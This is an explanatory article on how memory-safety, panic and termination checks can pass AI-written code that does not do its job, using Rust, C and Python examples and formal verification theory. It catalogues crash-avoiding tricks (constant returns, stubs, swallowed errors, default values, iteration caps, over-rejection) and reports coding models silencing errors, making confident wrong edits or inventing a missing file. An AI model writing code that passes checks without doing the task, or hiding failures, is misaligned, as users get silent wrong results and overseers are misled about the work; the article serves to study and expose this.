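# Crash-free but useless programs: what memory-safety, panic and termination checks miss in AI-written code

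## What memory-safety, panic and termination checks certify

Memory safety, panic-freedom and termination are requirements that a tool can check on any program without knowing what the program is for. A program that meets all three never accesses memory it isn't allowed to use, never aborts with an unrecoverable error, and always halts. Engineers have checked for violations for decades, mostly to keep attackers out and services running. Since language models began to write a large share of new software, the same checks have also been used to grade model-written programs, even when nobody has written down what those programs should compute.

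A *useless program* passes memory-safety, panic and termination checks but fails at its task on all or many inputs. Such programs get through because passing these checks establishes less than the word "verified" tends to suggest.

### The three properties

A *generic property* is a requirement that one can check on any program without knowing its purpose. *Memory safety*, the oldest concern of the three, means that the program never reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use. C leaves this to the programmer, who can violate it in two lines of code.

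```c
char name[8];
strcpy(name, input);   // overruns if input has 8 or more characters
```

The array has room for seven characters plus the zero byte that ends every C string. A longer input overwrites whatever lies next to the array in memory. That may be another variable, or the address where the program continues when the function ends. An attacker who can set that address can take control of the program.

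*Panic-freedom* means that no input makes the program stop itself with an unrecoverable error. In Rust, a language designed to prevent memory faults, such a stop is called a "panic". Where C would read past the end of an array, Rust checks the index against the array's length and panics.

```rust
let parts: Vec<&str> = line.split(',').collect();
let amount = parts[1];   // panics if the line has no comma
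```

It is better for a program to stop than to continue with bad data, but if the program is a server, one input line without a comma may still cause an outage.

*Termination* means that the program halts on every input. Here a programmer meant to skip blank lines:

```rust
let mut i = 0;
while i < lines.len() { if lines[i].is_empty() { continue; } i += 1; }
```

The `continue` jumps back to the top before `i` grows, so a single blank line keeps the loop running forever.

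All of these fragments work on most inputs, so such faults survive casual testing. A reader can recognise each fault without knowing what the surrounding program does. An overrun buffer, for example, is a fault in both a video decoder and a payroll system.

A *functional specification* defines the output or effect that one particular program must produce for each input, so it can't be used to grade other programs. For example, the complete specification for `total_cents`, a Rust function that adds up amounts of money from a list of text lines, has two rules. If every line is a whole number of cents, zero or more, and the sum fits in 64 bits, the function must return `Ok(sum)`. If a line is malformed or the sum does not fit, it must return `Err`. (`Ok` and `Err` are Rust's standard labels for a successful result and a failure that the caller can handle.)

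Verification tools usually take such requirements as a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true of the result when the program finishes. A strong postcondition for `total_cents` could specify the result for every possible list, while a weak one could require only that an empty list gives `Ok(0)` and allow any result for other lists.

A plausible first draft of the function, from a person or a model, looks like this:

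```rust
fn total_cents(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    let mut sum: u64 = 0;
    for line in lines {
        sum += line.parse::<u64>().unwrap();
    }
    Ok(sum)
}
```

`parse` tries to turn the text into a number, and `unwrap` returns the number if that worked and panics if it did not. The lines "250" and "100" give `Ok(350)`, but the line "abc" causes a panic that stops the program. The code is still memory-safe, because Rust's compiler enforces memory safety in any code that does not opt out with the keyword `unsafe`, and its loop always ends, because the list is finite.

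The draft has a second fault, in the `+=`. In Rust's debug builds, a sum too large for 64 bits causes a panic. In release builds, under the default settings, the sum wraps around and continues from zero, so the lines "18446744073709551615" and "1" give a wrong total, `Ok(0)`. Only the panic violates a generic property. The wrong total is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. The article notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

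### Checking by running

The easier way to look for violations is *fuzzing*, which runs a program on very many generated inputs in search of crashes. A typical fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random, keeps the variants that reach new parts of the code, and changes those again. The fuzzer needs an entry point, a small test program that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the code under test. For `total_cents`, the entry point would split the bytes into lines, call the function and discard the result. Almost any random text would then trigger the panic within a second.

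A panic is easy to notice because the program crashes, and a time limit catches hangs. Memory errors are harder to notice because a program that reads one byte past a buffer often keeps running normally. Fuzzing campaigns therefore use a *sanitizer*, instrumentation that reports memory errors and similar faults while the program runs. AddressSanitizer, the best known, puts forbidden zones around each buffer and checks memory accesses, so an overrun into one of those zones stops the program and produces a report.

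The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attacked a compression library written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers with built-in sanitizers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 executions, they found four crashing inputs and one memory vulnerability.

Passing a fuzz test means that no fault appeared on the inputs tried. An eight-byte input can take about 18 billion billion values, and a hundred million runs would cover roughly one in 184 billion of them. Fuzzers choose inputs far better than blind sampling would, so their odds of finding a bug are much better than this ratio, but they guarantee nothing about the inputs they didn't try. A time limit also can't distinguish a program that would never halt from one that needed another minute.

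### Checking by proof

A *verifier* is a tool that tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs by reasoning about the code instead of running it. Many verifiers translate the program and the property into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, which searches for an input that violates the property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

For the draft of `total_cents`, a proof of panic-freedom would have to show that `parse` succeeds on every line and that the sum never overflows. Neither is true, so the attempt fails at those two places. Termination can be proved, because the number of lines left to process drops by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero. The solver does not always find such an argument without hints. For Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) lists the hints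 users often have to supply: assertions, loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop) and "decreases" clauses, which name the shrinking quantity.

With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. This suits language models because, as the computer scientist Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025), a hallucinated proof does little harm if the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can settle termination for every program, so some true properties will go unproved, but this limit does not make the checker accept false ones.

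A pass here guarantees far more than a pass in fuzzing, because the property holds on every input. But the guarantee covers only the property as someone wrote it down, and only for a mathematical model of the machine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point about AI-written proofs in general, which can find real bugs and still leave open whether the code is correct. The Lean compression library shows why the limits of the model matter. Its proofs assumed that the Lean runtime underneath was correct, and the memory vulnerability that Claude's fuzzers found was a buffer overflow in that runtime. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Anyone reading a grade therefore needs to know which property was proved and what it was proved about.

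### Why graders like generic properties

Writing the proof used to be the most laborious part of formal verification. Kleppmann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines for each line of code. He expected AI to reduce that work and the main difficulty to become the specification, which means knowing whether the proved properties are the ones that matter.

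Recent projects support his point. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. But a reader still has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine semantics, and a human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. If one of those lines describes the wrong requirement, the kernel will accept a proof of that requirement.

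Older software often has no specification to start from. Python has a reference manual, but in unusual cases "Python" means whatever CPython, its standard implementation, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) set out to state precisely what CPython does. They had AI agents copy its functions into Lean, test each copy against the original and prove statements about it. Even with AI agents doing the work, 613,318 lines of Lean covered only 16% of CPython.

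Generic properties such as "does not crash, does not corrupt memory, halts" mean the same thing for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one. Anthropic regularly runs its models against roughly a thousand open-source repositories and grades the worst crash they can produce in each on a five-step severity scale. The same scale works for all of these unrelated programs, whereas writing a functional specification for each would be impractical. The models act as attackers in this exercise, but generic properties are just as convenient for grading new code.

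*lf-lean* describes a tool, built by the verification company Theorem, that generates specifications for a whole class of tasks at once. The tasks are translations of programs from Rocq to Lean. Because a translation must behave like the original, the tool can derive the specification from the original's source code. A program that a model writes from a request in plain English has no original, so a grader who doesn't want to write a specification for it has only the generic checks.

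### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove generic security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

The team started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, rather than writing a specification for each library. It turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs of this for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.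 The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

So the project proved for every input up to the size limit what a fuzzer had tested only on a sample. Read literally, "exits normally" also covers termination, because a program that hangs never exits, so the one statement combines memory safety, freedom from panics and termination. Only the "failed assertion" part can cover what a library is meant to do. If a fuzz test asserts that decompressing a compressed file must give back the original, the proof covers that too. If the test discards the library's output, as the entry point for `total_cents` would, the proof does not constrain that output.

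The guarantee also covers only single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory, and only the code that the chosen entry points exercise. According to OpenNET, it doesn't cover problems from multithreading, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware.

According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of library errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. EconoTimes and OpenNET both mention the patches, but neither reports any check that the patched libraries still do what they did before. The no-crash proof doesn't provide this check. If a patch made a parser reject valid files, the parser would still exit normally on every input, and the theorem would still be true. This concern doesn't apply to the libraries that needed no changes, whose proofs are among those Anthropic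 is publishing, because Claude proved the property of their original code.

Two of the project's side experiments did check whether code behaved correctly. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for it. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches CPython's semantics. The interpreter agreed with CPython on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. Unlike the no-crash proofs, both experiments needed an outside definition of correct behaviour, which RFC 1950 provided for zlib and CPython provided for the interpreter.

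The same question about patches arises for `total_cents`, at a size where one can see the whole answer. The draft panics on "abc" and needs a repair. Here is a good one:

```rust
fn total_cents(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    let mut sum: u64 = 0;
    for line in lines {
        let cents = line.parse::<u64>()
            .map_err(|_| format!("bad line: {line}"))?;
        sum = sum.checked_add(cents)
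            .ok_or("sum does not fit in 64 bits")?;
    }
    Ok(sum)
}
```

The `?` operator returns an error to the caller instead of panicking, and `checked_add` detects an overflow where the draft's `+=` would crash or wrap. The function now returns `Err` on "abc", still returns `Ok(350)` on "250" and "100", and meets the functional specification on every other list as well. A fuzzer can run on it all night without causing a crash, and a verifier can prove that it never panics and always halts.

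Neither tool checked whether the totals were correct. The fuzzer's entry point discarded them, and the proof of panic-freedom would hold for any number inside the `Ok`, so versions of `total_cents` that return wrong totals could also pass.

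## Why a program that does nothing passes

The simplest useless version of `total_cents` ignores its input:

```rust
fn total_cents(_lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    Ok(0)
}
```

This *constant program* returns the correct result for the empty list and for lists of zeros, but the wrong result for everything else. For example, it returns `Ok(0)` for "250" and "100" instead of `Ok(350)`, and for "abc" instead of an error. It still passes all three generic checks because it never crashes and always halts. Writing the grade as a formula shows why it passes and why more checks of the same kind would not help.

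### The grade as a formula

For a program p, the generic grade is this statement:

> For every input x, p(x) commits no memory error, does not panic, and halts.

The usual notation for such claims goes back to Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which combined a precondition P, a program S and a postcondition Q into what is now called a Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}. This means that if P is true when S starts, then Q is true when S finishes. If the starting state doesn't matter, P is "true", a formula that holds in every state.

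A triple in this original sense constrains a program's result only if the program finishes, so a version of `total_cents` whose body is just the endless loop `loop {}` satisfies it for any Q, including the complete specification. This weak reading is called *partial correctness*. In *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, Manna and Pnueli (1975) extended Hoare's method to *total correctness*, which also requires the program to halt.

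*Separation logic*, a version of Hoare's logic for programs that work with memory addresses, later added memory errors to the notation. A run that accesses an address it isn't allowed to use ends in a special state called "abort". Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, writes total correctness as [P] S [Q], which holds if, from every starting state that satisfies P, no run aborts or goes on forever, and every final state satisfies Q.

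Now count a panic as an abort too, and put "true" in both places:

```
[true] p [true]
```

Every state satisfies "true", so nothing is required of the final state. The only requirement is that every run finishes without aborting, whatever the input, which is the generic grade. An input limit, like the 64 MB one in the Anthropic and Theorem proofs, would replace the first "true" but not the second.

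A program can still fail to meet the postcondition "true". In *separation logic*, `[x] := 7` is the command that stores 7 at memory address x. *Separation and Information Hiding* (2009) uses it as an example of a command that has no valid postcondition, not even "true", when it starts from an arbitrary state, because x may not point to usable memory. The first draft of `total_cents` also fails, because it panics on "abc".

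The constant program does satisfy the triple, and the proof takes one line in the calculus of Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. Dijkstra writes wp(S, R) for the *weakest precondition*, the least one has to assume about the starting state to guarantee that S finishes properly with R true. If R is "true", this is exactly the condition for finishing properly. For an assignment x := E, the rule is to take R and replace each x in it by E. The constant program amounts to a single assignment, so:

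```
wp(result := Ok(0), true) = true
```

The formula "true" contains no `result` to replace, so it stays as it is. The program therefore finishes properly from every starting state. (The rule assumes that evaluating E cannot itself fail. `Ok(0)` reads no memory, does no arithmetic and calls nothing, so that is fine here.)

The proof doesn't depend on the number 0, so `Ok(7)` would also pass, as would a function that always returns an error. More generally, for any computable rule that assigns a result to each list of lines, however absurd, some program computes it without crashing, given enough memory, and that program passes. So the generic grade rejects many programs without ruling out any computable input-output behaviour.

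Hoare favoured nearly the opposite approach. Apart from ruling out infinite loops, he thought it was probably better to prove that a program's results are right if it finishes, and to rely on the machine to warn when a run exceeds one of the machine's limits, such as the range of numbers it can store. This makes some sense, because a crash is easier to notice than a wrong total.

### Safety, liveness and stopping at once

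*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties of programs into *safety properties*, which state that something will not happen, and *liveness properties*, which state that something must happen.

In Lamport's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The buffer holds at most b messages, and the safety property is that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The buffer starts empty, so the property holds even if neither process ever does anything. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

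*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the modern definition of liveness alongside a definition of safety. In the paper, a run is an infinite sequence of states, and a run that halts repeats its last state forever. A property P is a set of runs.

```
Safety:    if a run is not in P, it has a finite beginning α
           such that αβ is not in P for any continuation β.
Liveness:  every finite beginning α has some continuation β
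           such that αβ is in P.
```

A program violates a safety property at an identifiable moment, and nothing it does afterwards can repair the violation. There is no such moment for a liveness property, because the good thing it requires might still happen later.

Memory safety is a safety property. If a run has no memory errors, stopping it after any step leaves a shorter run that also has none, because it contains only steps from the original. The shortest such run contains only the starting state. A program that stops there makes no forbidden access because it makes no memory access at all. The same argument applies to panics.

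This argument doesn't cover every safety property, because stopping can itself be the bad thing. Alpern and Schneider mention the property that a variable x differs in any two successive states, which a halted run violates by repeating its last state. Partial correctness, which they also classify as safety, is a more important case. The bad thing there is halting in a state that violates the postcondition, and a program that stops at once usually does so.

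Liveness properties normally require a program to act. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is guaranteed service, which means that every request eventually gets an answer. A server that halts at startup violates this property. Termination is also a liveness property, but it requires only that the program complete its last instruction, and a program with almost no instructions does that soonest.

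| Property | Kind | `loop {}` | Constant program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | safety | passes | passes |
| Panic-freedom | safety | passes | passes |
| Termination | liveness | fails | passes |
| Partial correctness for `total_cents` | safety | passes | fails |

Total correctness requires both partial correctness and termination. The generic grade checks only termination, so it rejects the endless loop but passes the constant program, which terminates without being partially correct.

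Adding more generic properties does not change this. SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, uses a fixed list of them. Beyer and Strejček (2025), in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, report 33,353 tasks with C programs and six specifications: reachability, memory safety, memory cleanup, overflows, termination and data races. Reachability means that the program never reaches a marked error. In SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* it appears as `G ! call(reach_error())`, where `G` stands for "always" and `!` for "not". The following program satisfies all six:

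```c
int main(void) { return 0; }
```

It calls no error function, allocates nothing that it would have to free, adds no numbers and starts no threads.

### What deleting code preserves

Deleting code from a passing program can make it fail the checks, as three small examples show.

The C statement `if (i < n) total += amounts[i];` has a bounds check, so it reads from an array of n amounts only if the index i is below n. Without the check, it can read past the end of the array. In Rust, that read would cause a panic.

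Deleting an initialisation can be just as bad. In Reynolds's small programming language, `x := cons(0); [x] := 7` allocates a memory cell and then writes 7 into it. Deleting the allocation leaves only `[x] := 7`, the command without a valid postcondition. A C program that never sets its array index has a similar problem, because the index holds whatever happened to be in memory. Rust's compiler rejects a program that reads an unassigned variable, so a Rust program with this kind of deletion wouldn't compile.

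For the loop increment, Hoare's 1969 paper has a convenient example, a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

To divide 17 by 5, the program subtracts 5 three times and ends with quotient q = 3 and remainder r = 2. In *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, Apt and Olderog (2019) prove that it halts whenever the divisor y is greater than zero, because r shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Without `r := r − y`, r stays at 17 and the loop never ends. If only `q := 1 + q` is deleted, r still shrinks on every pass, so the program halts with the right remainder but a quotient of 0.

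The two deletions differ in what else depends on the deleted statement. A program will still pass the checks without a statement if no condition, no memory address and no operation that might fail depends on it. This is often true of statements that only build up the answer, but usually not of guards, allocations or loop counters. For example, the correct version of `total_cents` still passes if we delete the statement that adds `cents` to `sum`. The function still returns an error for a malformed line, but it returns `Ok(0)` for every list of valid amounts.

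Deleting code can also make a failing program pass. The first draft of `total_cents` could panic in two ways, both inside its loop. Removing the loop removes both panics and leaves the constant program. Some real patches eliminate crashes this way.

Deleting a single statement can break others that depend on it. Replacing a function's whole body with a constant avoids this problem because none of the original statements remain. Whether the larger program still passes then depends on what the function's type allows and what its callers do with the value.

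### Where a constant does not pass

Some return types carry a proof. In Lean, the proof language mentioned earlier, a function can promise to return a number together with a proof that the number is the right one:

```lean
def totalCents (amounts : List Nat) : { n : Nat // n = amounts.sum } :=
  ⟨amounts.sum, rfl⟩
```

A program that always returns 0 doesn't compile here, because the programmer would have to prove that 0 equals the sum of every possible list, which is false. But this is no longer a generic check, because somebody has written the functional specification into the type. Ordinary types exclude much less. For instance, a Rust function whose return type is a nonzero 64-bit number can't return 0, but it can return 1 every time.

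A function that always returns a constant can also be exposed when it makes a caller crash. Suppose a C function is meant to look up a customer's account and return a pointer to it. A version that always returns the null pointer is harmless by itself, but a caller that reads the balance through that pointer without checking it will crash. Similarly, if `total_cents` always returns `Ok(0)`, a caller that computes each line's share of the total will divide by zero, which panics in Rust. A grader who runs the callers too will therefore catch more than one who checks the function in isolation. This isn't a reliable defence, because returning `Ok(1)` would avoid the panic, and a model that writes the entire program can also replace the callers.

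Sometimes not crashing is the whole requirement. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the running kernel, where a fault could bring down the machine. A verifier inside the kernel inspects each program first. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, it rejects loops, then follows every possible path from the first instruction, tracking the range of values that each register and stack slot can hold. Newer kernels accept loops with a provable bound.

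The eBPF verifier accepts a program that does nothing, because the verifier's job is to protect the kernel. But an administrator who loaded that program to block hostile network traffic would still be exposed to the traffic. The generic check fully specifies what is required to protect the kernel, but not what the administrator wants the program to do. Someone who asks a model for a program is normally in the administrator's position.

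### The same problem in distributed computing

Decades ago, researchers in distributed computing added a condition to their definitions to rule out the constant program. In the *consensus problem*, several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on a common value, even if one of them crashes. Databases need something like this when several machines must agree whether to save or discard a transaction.

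Two natural requirements for consensus are agreement, which means that no two computers decide on different values, and termination, which means that the working computers eventually decide. As Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* observe, an algorithm can avoid a bad decision by never deciding, but that violates the problem statement. Such an algorithm is the counterpart of `loop {}`. A protocol in which every computer ignores its input and decides 0 is the counterpart of the constant program, and it meets both requirements.

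In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) prove that no protocol can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. Their *non-triviality* clause requires that both 0 and 1 be possible decisions, though perhaps for different starting values. This excludes a protocol that always decides 0, which would otherwise disprove the theorem because it needs no messages and survives any number of crashes.

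The proof uses the clause early. Suppose the starting values alone always determined the outcome. By the clause, some sets of starting values lead to 0 and others to 1. We can turn a set that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1 by flipping one computer's value at a time, so one of these flips must change the outcome. But if that computer crashes before it sends anything, the remaining computers receive the same messages whichever value it had. They therefore reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption. Hence some starting values leave the outcome open, and the rest of the proof shows how delayed messages can keep it open forever.

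The clause is weak, though. In a network without crashes, every computer could adopt the opposite of computer 1's value. Both decisions are possible, so this satisfies the clause, but if every computer starts with 1, they all decide 0. Many definitions therefore use a stricter clause called *validity*, which requires the decision to be one of the starting values. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) explains that validity excludes algorithms that decide "No" whatever the initial values, which would be "completely vacuous".

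A grader could apply the weak clause to code by requiring that a program's output change with its input. This would reject the constant program without anyone needing to know what the program is for. But it would also accept a version of `total_cents` that returns the number of lines, and reject a few legitimate programs that always give the same answer. To do better, a grader needs a postcondition stronger than "true", one that specifies something about the right answer, as validity does for consensus.

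### What a pass does establish

Under the rule of consequence in Hoare's logic, a program that guarantees some result R also guarantees everything that R implies. Every postcondition implies "true", so a program that meets a functional specification on all inputs, in the sense of total correctness, also satisfies [true] p [true]. A program that fails the generic grade therefore cannot be correct under any specification that requires a normal result for every input. The first draft of `total_cents` panicked on "abc", so it could not meet any such specification.

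A correct program must therefore pass the generic checks, and a proof that it passes covers every input in the model, which ordinary tests rarely come close to doing. Twenty tests with expected totals would expose the constant program, but they could easily miss a crash on a list they don't include.

In C, every other claim about a program also depends on memory safety. Once a program has written outside a buffer, the C standard places no requirements on what it does next, so even correctly written code for adding numbers may give any result.

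## How code avoids crashing without doing its job

A reviewer would notice the constant program at once, because it ignores its input. Other crash-avoiding code is harder to notice because it works on ordinary inputs and fails to do its job only where it would otherwise crash or hang. This is often a *silent failure*, in which the caller gets a normal-looking result and no error. Nearly every form of such code also has a legitimate use, so a tool that only searches for the pattern will flag good code too.

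### Leaving out the work

A *stub* is a function with a placeholder for a body. Rust's standard placeholder is `todo!()`, which panics when the program reaches it. Replacing it with an empty success removes the panic:

```rust
fn save_invoice(_invoice: &Invoice) -> Result<(), String> {
    Ok(())   // was: todo!()
}
```

The function now passes the check for panic-freedom. It reports success to its caller but doesn't write an invoice to disk. A stub is legitimate when the code is supposed to do nothing, as in a logger for users who have turned logging off, or a stand-in for a payment service during tests.

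*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a taxonomy drawn from repository histories, AI conversations and developer interviews, has a category for incorrect or unneeded stubs. It also lists 87 syntax and type errors and 50 instances in which AI-written code lacked some of the required functionality. The 50 include partly finished features, so they are not a count of stubs. Most syntax errors show up when someone compiles or runs the code, but missing functionality can pass every generic check.

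An *early return* skips the work on some inputs only. Suppose that `total_cents` once copied the amounts into an array with room for 1,000 of them. The 1,001st line would cause a panic in Rust and possibly a buffer overrun in C. A guard at the top prevents both, and it may stay in the code after someone has removed the array:

```rust
fn total_cents(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    if lines.len() > 1_000 {
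        return Ok(0);
    }
    let mut sum: u64 = 0;
    for line in lines {
        let cents = line.parse::<u64>()
            .map_err(|_| format!("bad line: {line}"))?;
        sum = sum.checked_add(cents)
            .ok_or("sum does not fit in 64 bits")?;
    }
    Ok(sum)
}
```

This *early-return program* is correct for inputs of up to 1,000 lines. For 1,001 lines of "1" it returns `Ok(0)`, which the caller can't distinguish from the total of a list of zeros. An early return is fine if it gives the same result as the full computation, as immediately returning `Ok(0)` for an empty list would.

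### Hiding errors

A *swallowed error* is one that the code catches and discards, so that the caller never learns of it. In Rust, an operation that can fail returns a `Result`, and the compiler warns a programmer who ignores it. Writing `let _ =` in front silences the warning:

```rust
file.write_all(data).unwrap();   // panics if the disk is full
let _ = file.write_all(data);    // carries on without the data
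```

The second line passes the panic-freedom check that the first one fails. The caller gets no sign of the failure, so nobody notices the loss until they open the file. Discarding the result is reasonable if the failure doesn't matter, for instance when a program deletes a temporary file that may already be gone.

Python reports most failures by raising an *exception*, which ends the program unless some code catches it. An uncaught exception is therefore Python's nearest equivalent of a panic. A broad handler catches nearly all of them:

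```python
total = 0
try:
    total = sum(int(line) for line in open(path))
except Exception:
    pass
```

The programmer may have been thinking of a missing file, but a malformed line, a file the program has no permission to read or a misspelt variable name inside the `try` block would also leave the total at 0. If the documentation says that a missing file means no amounts, `except FileNotFoundError` would be a legitimate handler, because it leaves every other error visible.

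A *default value on failure* goes one step further and puts an invented value where the real one should be. Rust has a method for this, `unwrap_or_default`, which returns zero for a number and an empty string for text if the operation failed. It takes only a small edit to get there from the `unwrap` in the first draft of `total_cents`:

```rust
fn total_cents(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
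    let mut sum: u64 = 0;
    for line in lines {
        let cents = line.parse::<u64>().unwrap_or_default();
        sum = sum.checked_add(cents)
            .ok_or("sum does not fit in 64 bits")?;
    }
    Ok(sum)
}
```

This *error-swallowing program* adds 0 for every line that `parse` rejects. It no longer panics on "abc", and it returns `Ok(350)` for the lines "250", "abc" and "100". The caller can't tell whether "abc" was a stray heading, which would make 350 the correct total, or what remains of a damaged payment of 9,000 cents.

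*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a LessWrong post, gives a similar example from database code. A function looks up a number, catches any error, logs a warning and returns 0. The caller can't tell a stored zero from a dropped connection, which could be disastrous if the number is a price. If the query has a bug, such as a wrong table name, the function may return 0 every time, and testers may not notice before users do. The post also mentions default values for dictionary keys that should always exist.

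Default values are legitimate when a missing value has an agreed meaning. If a program's documented timeout is 30 seconds unless the user sets one, then `settings.get("timeout", 30)` in Python is correct. In the database example, the price is missing because the lookup failed, not because someone chose to leave it unset.

### Numbers that wrap and loops that give up

Rust offers two ways to put a 64-bit number into 32 bits:

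```rust
let n: u64 = 4_294_967_297;
let a = u32::try_from(n).unwrap();   // panics: n is too large
let b = n as u32;                    // b is 1
```

The conversion with `as` never panics because it keeps only the lowest 32 bits. If `n` is an account number, the program continues with account 1. `wrapping_add` has a similar effect on sums. In the first draft of `total_cents`, it would remove the overflow panic from debug builds, so they would return the same wrong total as release builds.

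Hash functions and checksums are defined using arithmetic that wraps, so a panic on overflow would be a bug in them. Readers can't always tell from the code alone what its author wanted. In a small test in Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each translated into Python a C function that returns `n + 1`. All three wrote `n + 1` again. If that addition overflows in C, the standard leaves the result undefined, whereas Python's integers grow to fit. An exact translation therefore requires knowing what the C programmer expected to happen on overflow.

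A fixed limit on the number of passes does for termination what wrapping does for panics. The following code counts the lines that aren't blank, and it contains the bug from the endless loop shown earlier:

```rust
let (mut i, mut count) = (0, 0);
for _ in 0..10_000 {                       // was: loop
    if i >= lines.len() { break; }
    if lines[i].is_empty() { continue; }   // never gets past a blank line
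    count += 1;
    i += 1;
}
```

A blank third line keeps the `loop` version running forever. The version with the limit stays on that line for its remaining 9,998 passes, then leaves the loop with a count of 2, however many lines follow. It now halts on every input and returns a plausible number to its caller. It would also miscount a list of 20,000 lines without blanks, returning 10,000.

Deliberate limits are common in good code. A network client may try three times to reach a server, and a numerical solver may stop after a set number of rounds. These limits are acceptable because the code returns an error, or a note that the solver did not converge, so the caller knows that the limit ended the loop. Programmers who work in Lean, where a function normally needs a termination proof, sometimes pass it an extra number called *fuel*, which drops by one at each step and makes the proof trivial.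 The function's usefulness depends on how much fuel it gets and what it returns when the fuel runs out.

### Rejecting too much

A function can also avoid trouble by refusing difficult inputs. This *over-rejecting program* accepts no line longer than four characters:

```rust
fn total_cents(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    if lines.iter().any(|line| line.len() > 4) {
        return Err("line too long".to_string());
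    }
    let mut sum: u64 = 0;
    for line in lines {
        let cents = line.parse::<u64>()
            .map_err(|_| format!("bad line: {line}"))?;
        sum = sum.checked_add(cents)
            .ok_or("sum does not fit in 64 bits")?;
    }
    Ok(sum)
}
```

The guard makes overflow practically impossible. It limits each amount to 9,999, so the sum would need about 1.8 quadrillion lines to exceed 64 bits, and even the draft's plain `+=` would be safe. But the function also returns `Err` if any payment is 100 dollars (10,000 cents) or more.

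Unlike the other versions, this one fails visibly, so the caller can detect that no total is available and report the problem. But a function that refuses ordinary payments still isn't doing its job. Refusal is legitimate if the limit has a reason and users know about it, as when a web server rejects uploads above a stated size.

The three new versions differ from the correct one on different inputs:

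| Input | Correct | Error-swallowing | Early-return | Over-rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "250", "100" | `Ok(350)` | `Ok(350)` | `Ok(350)` | `Ok(350)` |
| "250", "abc" | `Err` | `Ok(250)` | `Err` | `Err` |
| 1,001 lines of "1" | `Ok(1001)` | `Ok(1001)` | `Ok(0)` | `Ok(1001)` |
| "10000" | `Ok(10000)` | `Ok(10000)` | `Ok(10000)` | `Err` |

All four are memory-safe, never panic and always halt.

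### How often models write such code

Practitioners' complaints came before most of the measurements. In October 2025, the AI researcher Karpathy (2025) posted that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions". He blamed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs.

Suppose a Python script tries to add 1 to the values in a column that is missing from its data table, and a user asks a model to fix the resulting error. No edit to the script can supply the missing data. A useful answer would point out that the column is missing, or print the names of the columns that do exist. An edit meant only to stop the error could use each row's position in the table instead of the missing values. The script would then run to the end and produce meaningless numbers.

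Coding agents differ widely in what they do when information is missing. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports tests in which agents had to change a repository without the files that held the necessary facts, with six or eight trials per configuration. Claude Opus reported the missing file in every trial. Codex CLI and opencode, two other coding agents, reported it in none and made a confident wrong edit each time. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, made up the missing file in three of eight trials. The samples are tiny, but a difference between every trial and none is hard to attribute to chance, so not every current model invents data.

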